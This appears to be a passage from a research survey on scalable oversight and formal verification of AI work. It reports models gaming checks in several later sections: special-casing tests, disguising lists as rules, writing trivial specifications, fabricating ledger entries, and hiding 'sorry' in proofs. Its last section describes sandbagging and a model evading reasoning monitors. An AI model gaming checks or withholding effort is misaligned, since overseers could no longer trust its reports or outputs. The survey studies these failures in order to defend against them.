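*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) instead designs the protocol mathematically. Its verifier can return an AI prover to a saved earlier state and continue the conversation from there. After a one-time preparation, the verifier runs in time nearly proportional to the length of the input, which can be much shorter than the computation being checked. But the method applies only to well-defined computations that consult an outside source of answers, and only if changing a few of those answers would not change the result.

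### Tests on larger models

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, measured how useful the reasoning of twelve open-weight models was to much weaker ones. They cut off a strong model's reasoning at different points, had a small model continue from there, and recorded how often it reached the correct answer. They used only reasoning that had led to correct answers.

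More accurate models tended to write reasoning that helped the small models less, but the correlation was modest, at −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate, at 81%, but ranked eleventh for helpfulness. Kimi-K2-Thinking, the third most accurate, ranked first. A strong model can therefore write reasoning that weaker models can follow, but training for correct answers does not ensure that it will.

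In mathematics, the more helpful a model's reasoning was by this measure, the more often a weak model was right when it flagged a solution as wrong (a rank correlation of about 0.9). On graduate-level science questions, where clear writing cannot make up for facts the checker does not know, this relationship disappeared once Roytburg and colleagues controlled for the length of the reasoning. They also found that three reward models, which developers use to score outputs during training, did not give higher scores to reasoning that helped weaker models.

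#### Rewarding reasoning that another model can continue

A developer can turn this kind of test into a reward. In *Beyond Correctness*, Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by cutting off its reasoning at a random point, 30% to 90% of the way through, and having a 3-billion-parameter model finish it. The larger model earned most of its reward when the smaller one reached the correct answer.

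Compared with rewarding only the larger model's own answers, this training raised accuracy from 76.2% to 77.0% on the MATH-500 test and from 89.4% to 92.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. However, the method has no sneaky prover. It rewards reasoning that leads a cooperative partner to the right answer, which does not train either model to reject a convincing mistake. The larger model could also earn the reward by stating the answer early.

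*Tandem Training for Language Models* (2025) proposes a similar method, in which a frozen weak model takes over at random moments while the strong model is writing. The strong model succeeds only if the weak one can carry on from its steps. Training on correct answers alone can make a model's reasoning hard to read and lead it to mix languages, and *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Jiao, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) studies tandem training as a remedy.

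#### A large verifier for written proofs

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier on the much harder task of judging olympiad proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose. Mathematicians scored a set of proofs as 1 for complete, 0.5 for minor errors or 0 for fundamentally flawed. Without an answer key, the verifier learned to predict these scores and list the errors.

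In the first version of this training, the verifier could earn full reward for giving a bad proof the right score even if it invented the errors it listed. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model to check whether the errors were real and justified the score. With its feedback, the average quality of the verifier's reports, as rated by the second model itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

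As the proof-writing model improved, the verifier needed new examples that were difficult for it. In the last two rounds, repeated runs of the two checking models labelled these examples without human help. Experts gave the finished system 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates.

These results are good evidence that a trained verifier can guide a model on difficult proofs, but not that a weaker checker could. The proof writer started each round as a copy of the verifier, so the verifier was not much weaker than the writer. No one trained a prover to write convincing false proofs, so the results provide little evidence about deliberate deception.

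### Rewarding single steps of a formal proof

If a model writes its proof in Lean, the developer does not need to train a verifier. Most such training rewards only complete proofs that Lean accepts. A proof that fails after 20 steps gets the same reward as one that fails at the first step, although Lean's error messages show where each went wrong.

In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) used these messages to score individual steps. Every step of an accepted proof scores 1. In a failed proof, each step before the first error scores −0.05, and the faulty step and all later ones score −0.1. Later steps get the lower score even if Lean finds no error in them, because they build on an invalid one. The valid early steps still get a small penalty because a step can be valid without bringing the proof closer to its goal.

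Training subtracts the theorem's success rate from each score, so failures are penalized more on easy theorems. It applies the result to the first token of each step, which usually names the proof command and so determines what the step does. A separate reward for the whole proof applies to every token.

The table shows the share of theorems that one 7-billion-parameter model, STP-Lean, proved within 32 or 64 attempts.

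| Training | MiniF2F, 32 | MiniF2F, 64 | ProofNet, 32 | ProofNet, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 55.9% | 56.7% | 17.2% | 19.1% |
| Reward for whole proofs only | 55.7% | 57.9% | 17.4% | 19.0% |
| Step scores added, same penalty for every failed step | 57.7% | 58.7% | 17.6% | 18.1% |
| Step scores added, smaller penalty before the first error | 57.1% | 59.2% | 18.6% | 19.0% |

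The full method did at least as well as rewarding whole proofs alone in all four columns, but the gains were small, and repeated runs varied by up to about a percentage point. The third row is a control because its scores contain no information about where a proof failed. It still shows most of the improvement on MiniF2F, so knowing which step failed explains little of the gain there. That information seems to have mattered more on ProofNet.

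These rewards help a model find proofs without changing how Lean checks them, so a badly designed step score can waste training but cannot make Lean accept a false theorem.

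## How much of the overseer's work the checks remove

A check can be perfectly reliable and still leave an overseer with most of the work. The overseer still has to judge whether the specification is right, run the checker, review whatever the specification leaves out, and look into rejected outputs that turn out to be fine.

### Counting the remaining work

For one output, the remaining work is

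S/n + k + (1 − c)T + fA.

- S is the time it takes to judge the specification, and n is the number of outputs that share it.
- k is the overseer's time to run the checker and read the verdict.
- T is the time a full review would take without any check, and c is the share of that review that the check makes unnecessary.
- f is the share of outputs that raise a false alarm, and A is the time it takes to clear one.

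The numbers in this example are assumed. A full review takes 60 minutes, and the check covers 70% of it. Judging the specification takes two hours, but 40 outputs share it. One output in ten raises a false alarm, which takes 20 minutes to clear. The table gives minutes per output.

| | Specification | Checker | Uncovered part | False alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | – | – | 60 | – | 60 |
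| Slow check | 3 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 43 |
| Fast check | 3 | 2 | 18 | 2 | 25 |
| Free check | 3 | 0 | 18 | 2 | 23 |
| Fast check, 90% coverage | 3 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 13 |

Once the check is fast, making it instant saves only two more minutes, while raising its coverage from 70% to 90% saves twelve. At 70% coverage, the overseer still needs at least 18 minutes per output and so can handle at most 3.3 times as many outputs. Amdahl's law describes the same limit for programs in which only part of the work can run faster.

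Judging the specification adds little work per output here because 40 outputs share it. For a single output, judging the specification would take twice as long as the full review. The same problem arises when a theorem's statement rests on thousands of lines of new definitions, because the overseer has to judge those definitions however quickly a kernel checks the proof.

The formula may overstate how much work the checks remove. It assumes that a reviewer can skip the covered part, but judging the rest may require understanding the whole output.

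A check saves little time for someone who would only have skimmed the code, though it does add assurance. Many people don't review everything. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed 116 developers, and only 25% reported thoroughly reading every line of AI-generated code before running it. Nearly all (99.1%) had at least once accepted AI code that later turned out to have a subtle bug.

### Weaker models reviewing coding agents

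False alarms can create far more work than they do in this example. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured them with AI models as the reviewers. They collected 411 traces of coding agents trying to fix reported software problems, each containing the agent's steps and its code change, or patch. GPT-5.4 produced 232 of the traces, Claude Sonnet 5 produced 120 and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 59. Official tests hidden from the agents determined whether each patch was right. Six older or smaller models then accepted or rejected patches, or answered "uncertain".

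The agent failed in 101 of the 154 GPT-5.4 traces in the main set, most often by leaving something out. In one case, a setting in the web framework Django was supposed to accept only True or False. The agent's patch checked whether the value was in (True, False), but Python treats the number 1 as equal to True, so the patch still accepted 1. The patch looked fine because it edited the right code and included a test.

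#### Organised but unchecked evidence

Guo and colleagues used 32 of these traces to design their methods. The smallest reviewer, Llama 3.1 8B, accepted all nine patches that had omissions when it saw only the patch. GPT-4.1 caught only 27% of the defects, though it rejected almost no good patches. Giving reviewers the full trace did not solve the problem.

The reviewers then received organised notes that set the changed code beside the requirements and listed possible omissions, but nothing independently checked the notes. The notes made reviewers more suspicious of every patch. GPT-4.1 now caught 91% of the defects but also rejected 86% of the good patches.

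#### Official test results

The reviewers then received the official test results. The table compares the two kinds of evidence on the other 122 traces, 90 defective and 32 good.

| Reviewer | Defects caught, unchecked notes | Defects caught, test results | Good patches rejected, unchecked notes | Good patches rejected, test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 98% | 75% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 69% | 96% | 66% | 9% |
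| Qwen 2.5 72B | 43% | 91% | 44% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 51% | 100% | 41% | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 28% | 90% | 19% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 100% | 62% | 0% |

Five of the six reviewers improved on both measures, and GPT-OSS 120B and GPT-4.1 classified all 122 traces correctly. Larger reviewers were not consistently better.

Guo and colleagues call this an upper bound, and it is a generous one, because the same tests defined which patches counted as correct and the prompt told reviewers to reject a patch if relevant tests had failed. The experiment therefore shows that a weak reviewer can use a decisive test result, but not that it can find a defect. Llama sometimes misread even these results. In a separate set, it rejected 10 of 61 correct patches, in one case claiming that the tests had failed while citing a line showing that they had passed. Guo and colleagues recommend having a program act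 on clear results so that no small model has to read them.

#### A version without official tests

New work has no official tests, so they also built a version that could run in practice:

1. Reject the submission if it changes no code.
2. Reject it if the patch introduces an error that a program can find without running the code.
3. Have a model write a test for the requested behaviour, and keep the test only if the original code fails it. Accept the patch if it passes and reject it if it fails.
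4. Send everything else to Llama, which votes five times and may abstain.

On 121 of the held-out traces, this procedure caught 76% of defects but rejected 66% of good patches. On the Gemini traces, it caught 80% of defects and rejected 67% of good patches. The first three steps settled only 36 of the 121 cases. The other 85 went to Llama, which made 19 of the 21 false rejections.

The generated tests were weak evidence too. About 30% of all held-out patches that changed any code were right, and the rate was still 30% among patches that passed a generated test, so a pass was almost uninformative. A failure was more informative, since 82% of the patches that failed were defective, compared with about 70% of all patches that changed code.

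With a better agent, these rates would waste much of the overseer's time. Suppose 80 of every 100 patches are good and the rates stay the same. The procedure would reject about 53 good patches and 15 of the 20 defective ones. An overseer who rechecked every rejection would review about 68 patches, most of them good, and would still miss five defective ones.

### Timing people

Studies that time people checking outputs mostly find modest savings. In these studies, a person still has to read the evidence, such as the data references in SymGen, which cut checking time by 20%. In *HoT* (2025), a model highlighted the facts in a question that its answer relied on. People took 47 seconds on average to judge an answer with highlights and 62 seconds without. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) reports that interactive explanations made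 people more accurate than plain written reasoning did, but the drop in time from 64.7 to 57.9 seconds was not statistically significant.

Evidence seems to help most when the answer is right. *PageGuide* (2026) tested a browser extension that shows users where the evidence for an answer is on a web page. Average checking time fell from 73 to 67 seconds overall and from 82 to 71 seconds for correct answers, but barely changed for wrong ones. Users' accuracy in judging the answers rose from 71% to 86% for correct answers and from 60% to 70% for wrong ones.

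*HANSEL* (2026) found that interactive evidence helped people verify web agents' answers faster and with less effort. Its time comparison covers only the 88 trials in which participants reached the right verdict.

The amount and order of evidence also affect how well people verify claims. In *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026), participants received either evidence sentences one at a time, with the most useful first, or a selection made by a language model. They successfully verified 94% of claims with the ranked sentences and 74% with the selection. They read more than they needed in 10% of cases with the ranked sentences and 35% with the selection.

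Extra material can slow reviewers down. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which an AI system drafted fixes in response to reviewers' comments. Reviewers who could see the drafts spent 5.5% longer looking at the code, because they felt responsible for checking the drafts as well. Hiding the drafts from reviewers by default removed the effect. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), developers took longest when they received full explanations, though the difference was not statistically significant. It therefore makes sense to have a program check the certificate and to show people only the verdict.

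*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that when reviewers check complicated logic, they rely less on trust and the author's explanations for AI-written code than for human-written code, but they don't use more kinds of check overall.

None of these studies timed people who could rely on a formal proof. A proof should save much more time on the part of the task it covers, and the total saving would then depend on how large that part is.

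### How many rules a program can enforce

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, measured coverage for AI agents that use tools, starting with 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security. They found that 61% of the benchmarks gave the agent no rules, and another 24% gave only goals such as refusing "anything unsafe". Only five set out checkable rules for an agent's behaviour in general, and all five concerned specialised agents, such as an airline's booking assistant.

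They then classified the rules for three specialised agents and found that ordinary program code could enforce 93 of 126, or 74%:

| Agent | Enforceable rules |
|---|---|
| Customer service | 42 of 51 |
| In-car assistant | 17 of 18 |
| Medical records | 34 of 57 |

All but five of the 93 needed only simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer before cancelling it. The rules that code could not enforce concerned tone, invented information, the order of steps in a conversation, and common sense. For example, one rule forbids the agent to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". A program can enforce that, but it is stricter than the original rule, because a customer who writes "I want my money back" would get no compensation.

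The 74% is not an estimate of c in the formula above. It comes from agents with written rules, which most benchmarks lack, and language models wrote the medical policy. It also counts every rule equally, although a ban on inventing information could take longer to review than all the ticket rules together.

Models can reduce the work of turning rules into code. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), automatic translation covered more of a medical policy than handwritten guardrails did. But some rules that look formal depend on a judgment. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) gives the example of a rule that depends on whether data "contains PII" (information that identifies a person). Only a fallible judge can decide that, so a guarantee built on the rule is no more reliable than the judge.

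### The dispute over what can be specified

Some researchers expect much of AI oversight to rely on formal specifications. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, proposes that a person write a specification, an AI write both a program and a proof, and a checker of about 300 lines verify the proof. Neural networks would discover new algorithms, but people would deploy only the verified programs. At the time, models solved 27% of such tasks in Lean, and Tegmark expected rapid improvement. GPT-5.4 has since achieved 95% on part of the same benchmark, which bears out this prediction.

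In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues apply the idea to systems that act in the physical world. Their approach has three components: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification according to the model. If nobody can define the harm formally or find a proof, the guarantee may instead be an estimated upper limit on the probability of harm.

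*Scalable formal oversight* is a broader term for using formal methods to audit the work of models that may be misaligned. In *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program*, Max von Hippel argues that the reliability of this approach does not depend on the model, because the checker is the same whoever wrote the proof. But von Hippel says that nobody has come close to making specifications easy enough to write, and that the programme probably cannot work until someone does. In a letter, *Proofs, Not Prayers*, von Hippel accepts that the approach would not stop a model from teaching someone to make a chemical weapon.

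Critics think such gaps include the harms that matter most. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes Andrew Dickson, who argues that a proof can cover only a simplified model of the world. For instance, engineers formally verified software for the Perseverance lander, but this proved nothing about the physical landing on Mars. Dickson does not expect anyone to build provably safe DNA synthesis machines or chatbots that provably never misinform. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says the biology alone would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety.

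#### The example of DNA synthesis

Ammann replies that a model of the world need not be exact if it errs on the safe side. To show that a virus cannot infect people, a verifier could compare each of the virus's proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells, instead of simulating a human body. It would clear the virus only if no pair could let it into a cell. This test would also block some useful gene therapies.

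Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 paper, proposes a simpler solution in the discussion below Ammann's post. A biosafety board would approve a list of DNA sequences, and the machine would make only those. A program can easily check whether a sequence is on the list.

Both proposals replace a property that nobody can state with one that a program can test, but both still leave work for people. Ammann's test would produce false alarms, and someone would have to establish that it errs on the safe side. With Omohundro's list, the board would still have to judge the biology of every new sequence.

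#### Where the two sides part

The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Ammann accepts that natural language is too open for this approach, and recommends it for well-understood systems such as power grids and supply chains, not for chatbots. The critics support verified software.

Ammann thinks a model of a physical system can be cautious enough to trust and still permit useful actions, with AI helping to build the model and a monitor switching to a backup system when its predictions fail. One critic in the discussion calls this claim "risible" and asks for a demonstration.

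They also disagree about how much of the danger lies in systems that people understand well. The same critic complains that advocates point to closed, well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but to the dangers of advanced AI in general to argue that it is important. Another critic asks what share of economically valuable work would remain if people used powerful AI only where they could formally verify its answers. That share is close to c in the formula, with tasks weighted by their value.

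The advocates' best evidence comes from software. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a programme at the British research agency ARIA, Ammann cites an American defence project that put verified components into real systems, including a piloted helicopter. The components withstood sustained attempts to break into them.

There is much less evidence about physical systems. ARIA's programme originally aimed to show that AI could control such systems under mathematical guarantees. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple instead named a formally verified firewall as the leading candidate for a demonstration, and the 2026 plan starts with cybersecurity. Dalrymple explained that AI was advancing faster than expected and that software projects give quicker feedback. The change postpones the test that would answer the critics, but given these reasons, it does not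 show that the original aim was infeasible.

Better tools for writing specifications would not settle the dispute either. A commenter on von Hippel's post points out, and von Hippel agrees, that a machine still could not check whether a specification captures what matters in the world.

Records of real failures would provide more direct evidence. Investigators could check whether a rule written beforehand would have blocked each failure. Koomullil's file-system test did something similar on a small scale with planted unsafe actions.

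## Outputs that pass the check without doing the task

A sound checker accepts only outputs that meet the specification, but some of those outputs may not do the task. If S is the set of outputs that meet the specification and T is the set that do the task, an overseer can rely on a pass only if S lies inside T. *Specification hacking* means producing an output that is in S but not in T.

Training and search make such outputs more common. Suppose that in every 1,000 attempts, a model writes one program that solves the problem properly and ten that exploit a gap in the specification. The checker accepts both kinds, so ten of every eleven rewarded programs are exploits, and training makes the model more likely to write them. A false-acceptance rate of zero doesn't prevent this, because the exploits meet the specification.

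An output can pass without doing the task for several reasons:

- The specification supplied with the task is too weak.
- The model writes the specification itself and makes it trivial.
- The checker or the software around it has a flaw.
- The model adjusts its evidence to fit the check, as when models invented ledger entries to match a bank statement.

### Weak specifications in training

In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write verified programs in Dafny. Each task gave the model a formal specification of a programming problem and required it to write the code. Programs that Dafny verified earned the full reward, and those that only compiled earned part of it. On held-out tasks, the average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1% of the maximum.

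Tan then read the model's answers to five of these tasks and found that they had settled into short, repeated templates. One specification, for a packing problem, required only that the result not be negative, and the model's program returned 0 for every input. Another, about the area of a farm, included a helper function that calculated the answer, and the model's program called it. Dafny verified both programs correctly, since they met their specifications.

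Tan treats both programs as specification hacking, but only the first is useless. The second gives the right area, so someone who needs the program loses nothing, though the developer learns little about whether the model can write such a program unaided. Five tasks are too few to show how much of the increase came from such answers.

#### Filtering the tasks

To remove weak specifications, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate the 2,334 Dafny tasks in the Vericoding benchmark on their difficulty, their faithfulness to the original problem, and how much of the solution they gave away. Filtering on these ratings left 1,149 tasks. When Tan repeated the training on them, the held-out reward peaked at 24.7% and ended at 9.7%.

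Multi-turn training, in which the model sees Dafny's error messages and can revise its program up to three times, did better. Tan summarises the improvement as a rise from 9.7% to 31.1%, but the two figures come from different models. The 31.1% is for a 30-billion-parameter model with four attempts per task, which passed 5.4% before training. This model seldom made good use of the error messages. In the held-out runs that Tan logged, 87 of the 90 verified programs passed on the first attempt.

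Filtering makes the reward more faithful to the task but also harder to learn from. The training method compares several answers to the same task, so it learns only when some of them pass and others fail. If each of k answers passes with probability p, the chance of a mixed result is

1 − pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With eight answers, this probability is 99% if half of all answers pass, but less than 8% if one in a hundred does. Removing exploitable tasks removes many easy passes, so more of the remaining tasks have pass rates closer to one in a hundred.

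### Rules that fit only the examples

A specification can also be too weak because it tests an answer on only a few cases. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied this with logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars and states which trains go east and which go west. The model must find a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The checker then checks whether the rule gives the right direction for every train in the puzzle.

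Some models answered with a list of the eastbound trains instead of a rule. The list passes the check because it classifies every train correctly, but it can't be used to classify a new train. GPT-5 once disguised such a list as a rule that referred to individual cars by name.

To expose these answers, Helff and colleagues rechecked each one on a copy of the puzzle in which every train and car had a new name but the same properties. A rule about red cars still works on the copy, while a list of the old names fails. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed on the original puzzle and failed on the copy.

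| Model | Shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles | Hardest 250 puzzles solved with a real rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 83 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 | 3% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 13 | 2% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0 | 2% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 0 | 2% |

More than 90% of the shortcuts came from the harder half of the puzzles. More reasoning effort helped GPT-5 mini find real rules, but it also led to more shortcuts.

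Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to reinforcement learning that rewards any output a checking program accepts. None of the models they classed as trained without it took a shortcut. This comparison is only suggestive, because they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models and because two OLMo models trained with such rewards also took no shortcuts. OLMo 3.1 32B, which had more of this training than OLMo 3 32B, did take shortcuts.

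A controlled experiment provides better evidence. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, rewarding one using the original check and the other using the renamed puzzles. After about 250 steps, the first copy began to score better on the original check than on the renamed one, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. The second copy's gap stayed near zero.

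#### Keeping a check out of training

In the first of these runs, the renamed puzzles revealed the problem because they were not part of the reward. A developer who finds such a gap can add the second check to the reward, as in the other run, but then needs a new check to look for remaining shortcuts. Hidden tests for programs lose their value in the same way if developers train models on them or repeatedly use them to choose between models.

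Renaming takes little computing, but someone has to know which changes leave the right answer unchanged. It also catches only shortcuts that depend on names. A rule that described each eastbound train by its cars' colours and lengths could pass on both the original and renamed versions and still be no more general than a list of the trains' names.

### Tests that contradict the task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often coding agents adjust a program to fit its tests. It alters the tests so that they contradict the task's description. A program that follows the description must fail, so every pass comes from exploiting the tests.

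In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) ran three current models on the benchmark's shorter programming problems. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 21.7% of the impossible tasks, Opus 5.5 passed 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7%. In half the tasks the tests also contradicted each other, and no model passed any of these. In the other half only one expected value was wrong, and Sonnet passed 43% of them. Every cheat was a special case in the code that made the faulty test pass.

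The rate may be much higher on tasks from real code repositories. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) reports 81% for GPT-5.6 Sol but does not explain how it was measured.

Adding a sentence to the prompt greatly reduced cheating in Ghosh's tests. On one set of 60 impossible tasks, Sonnet's cheats fell from 22 to 8 with a warning that an AI reviewer would read the transcript, and to 1 with an instruction not to special-case tests. Sonnet still passed about as many of the unaltered tasks as before. Such sentences are easy to add, but their effect may not last through longer work. In AccountingBench, models eventually made up entries despite an explicit ban.

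Asking for a report also helped. When Ghosh asked the models to describe what they had done, they named the special case in all 55 cheats studied. Sonnet and Opus had not mentioned it in any of their 52 cheats before being asked.

#### Broken tasks and hidden opportunities

Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) object in *CheatBench* that an agent given inconsistent tests may repair the task and say so openly, which is not dishonest. Their own benchmark uses tasks that look feasible and plants an opportunity to cheat, such as a file containing another candidate's work. Average cheating rates over ten categories ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7, with 47% for GPT-6 Astra.

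These rates are not comparable with Ghosh's, because most of the categories measure whether an agent looks up a planted answer. Checking the final answer would often miss this. In the mathematics category, agents must prove an open conjecture independently, and opening an archive that appears to hold a proof counts as cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 opened the archive or tried to in 62% of its attempts. A proof assistant would accept a valid proof copied from such an archive, although the copy would not be evidence of the agent's own ability.

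#### Proving that a task is defective

Biyani and Dvijotham's system, SpecGuard, looks for contradictions before a coding agent starts work. A developer could screen training tasks in the same way. The system has four steps:

1. One agent reads the description and the code, but not the tests, and writes a Lean specification that can be run like a program.
2. A second agent translates the tests into Lean.
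3. A third connects each test to the specification.
4. Lean checks whether the specification fails any of the tests.

For example, one task is to make the web framework Django write years with four digits, so that year 1 becomes "0001". The altered test expects "001". Lean can prove that the specification fails this test, and therefore that any program that agrees with the specification fails it.

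The table compares SpecGuard with a majority vote of five model judgments on 349 repository tasks. Both used GPT-5.6 Sol.

| | SpecGuard | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictions detected | 57.0% | 60.2% |
| Contradictions proved in Lean | 51.1% | – |
| Contradictory tasks declared sound | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| Contradictory tasks left undecided | 34.9% | 0% |
| Sound tasks wrongly flagged | 6.0% | 2.3% |
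| Cost per task | $0.26 | $0.84 |

SpecGuard's advantage is that it usually leaves a case undecided when it cannot find the contradiction, while the judge labels the task sound. A developer who also held back the undecided tasks would catch about 92% of the contradictions but lose about 24% of the sound tasks. On 22 real conflicts from GitHub, SpecGuard found nine, missed one and left twelve undecided.

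A Lean certificate's reliability depends on the translations behind it. An expert examined 60 certificates and judged 52 faithful to the task, two weak and six spurious. In one example, the proof never compared the specification with what the test required, although the verdict happened to be right.

SpecGuard also does not check for tests that are merely too weak. It would not flag Tan's packing task, because a correct program can satisfy a specification that requires only a result of at least zero.

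### Specifications that the model writes itself

A model that writes its own specification can write one that every program satisfies, such as the Dafny postcondition `ensures true`. In *SpecRL*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write specifications for existing programs and gave no reward for trivial ones like this. They also rewarded the models for specifications that rejected wrong outputs, which they created by running each program on some inputs and replacing its outputs with plausible errors.

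One example is a program that returns the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty. A weak specification covers only non-empty lists and requires that no entry be larger than the result. A stronger one also requires the result to be in the list.

| Input | Real output | Wrong output | Weak specification | Stronger specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 14 | accepts | rejects |
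| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 100 | accepts | rejects |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 3 | rejects | rejects |
| empty list | −1 | 99 | accepts | accepts |

Dafny can verify the program against either specification, so verification alone would reward both specifications equally. On the wrong outputs, the weak specification scores 1/4 and the stronger one 3/4, and this score makes up half of the total reward.

Huang and colleagues compared the method with fine-tuning on existing examples, using a 7-billion-parameter model and a benchmark not used in the reinforcement learning. With eight attempts per program, the share of programs for which a specification verified rose from 11.2% to 16.8%. The share of wrong outputs rejected rose from 21.4% to 27.0%. Both rates are still low despite these gains.

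A model can learn to reject a finite set of wrong outputs by writing specifications that the programs often do not meet. When Huang and colleagues stopped requiring Dafny to verify the program in an experiment with a smaller model, the model rejected more wrong outputs than before, but fewer of its specifications verified than after fine-tuning alone.

Creating the incorrect outputs cost about $250. Training four models took about 3,160 GPU-hours, and scoring the answers took nearly half the time in each training step.

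#### Separate authors

Huang and colleagues' method treats the program's real output as correct, so a specification that describes a bug in the program can earn full reward. To detect the bug, an overseer needs a specification from a source other than the program, such as its description or the person who asked for it.

SpecGuard offers some evidence that a model can write a specification. Biyani and Dvijotham had a model write specifications for 187 small tasks from the VERINA benchmark, and Lean proved 180 of them equivalent to human-written ones. On larger repositories, difficulty matching the specification to the tests caused 69% of the wrong verdicts that Biyani and Dvijotham examined.

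Having two accounts of a task written separately thus adds the work of reconciling them. It also protects only against mistakes that the writers do not share. SpecGuard used the same model for all three agents in each run, so the agents could have misread a description in the same way.

### Flaws around the checker

Bugs in Lean's kernel are rare, and many of the planted defects that got past Philipp's system were in the tools around its verified checkers. Bodla and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, found a similar weakness in a common way of scoring provers. Their evaluation software accepted a proof if it compiled and a text search found no `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof. Some proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B passed both tests but still depended on `sorry`.

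Lean's list of axioms revealed the gaps. The table shows how many of the 659 university competition problems in PutnamBench the model appeared to solve before and after Bodla and Yang checked this list.

| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before audit | Solved after audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Independent attempts | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
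| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

With tree search and 128 attempts, 19 of 44 apparent solutions were false. Bodla and Yang don't claim that the search caused the higher numbers, and the two other provers they tested produced no such proofs. The remedy takes only one extra command and a recompilation per proof.

#### Auditing the statement

A clean list of axioms does not show that a proof is of the original theorem. An agent may have weakened the statement, as the one working on the CertiCoq compiler did. Liu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *ProsaBuddy*, built a system that proves in Rocq that computer tasks will meet their deadlines. Its audit accepts a proof only if it passes three tests:

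1. Rocq compiles the file and finds no unfinished goals.
2. The proof contains only commands that advance or inspect it. Commands that could add an axiom or change a definition are forbidden.
3. Everything outside the proof matches a copy saved before the agent started, apart from imports from two trusted libraries.

The agent cannot edit the libraries, and the audit runs in a separate process that the agent's changes to Rocq cannot affect.

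The audit can reject valid proofs, for example if they use a forbidden command harmlessly. ProsaBuddy still proved 17 of 24 lemmas from scheduling research under the audit's rules.

A larger drawback is how much the overseer has to trust. Because the audit reads the source file instead of the finished proof term, it depends on the kernel, the compiler, the libraries, the permitted proof commands, the parser and the audit script itself, which Liu and colleagues have not formally verified. Comparator, the Lean tool described earlier, reduces this problem by comparing the statement in the exported proof with a trusted copy.

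### Withheld effort

Even a perfect specification and checker can test only the output the model delivers. Suppose an overseer asks for a faster version of a program, and the specification requires the same results in less time. A model that could have halved the running time might deliver a version that saves 5%, which would still pass every check. If the model delivers nothing, the overseer cannot tell from the check whether it was unable or unwilling.

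Some certificates rule this out by showing that no better answer exists. For example, a certificate can prove that a number is the greatest common divisor, or that every other delivery route is longer. For most research and programming tasks, nobody can prove that an answer is the best possible.

Monitoring a model's reasoning may not reveal that it is withholding effort either. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model could evade monitors that read its reasoning. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model sometimes avoided detection by deliberately underperforming.

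This evidence comes largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, so it shows what the model can do but not how often it holds back in ordinary work. OpenAI also found that the model was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

If a model withholds effort, any single output could look like an honest failure on a hard problem. An overseer could look for withheld effort by comparing many outputs. For example, the overseer could give the model equally hard tasks with different stated purposes and see whether it does worse when the task has a particular purpose.

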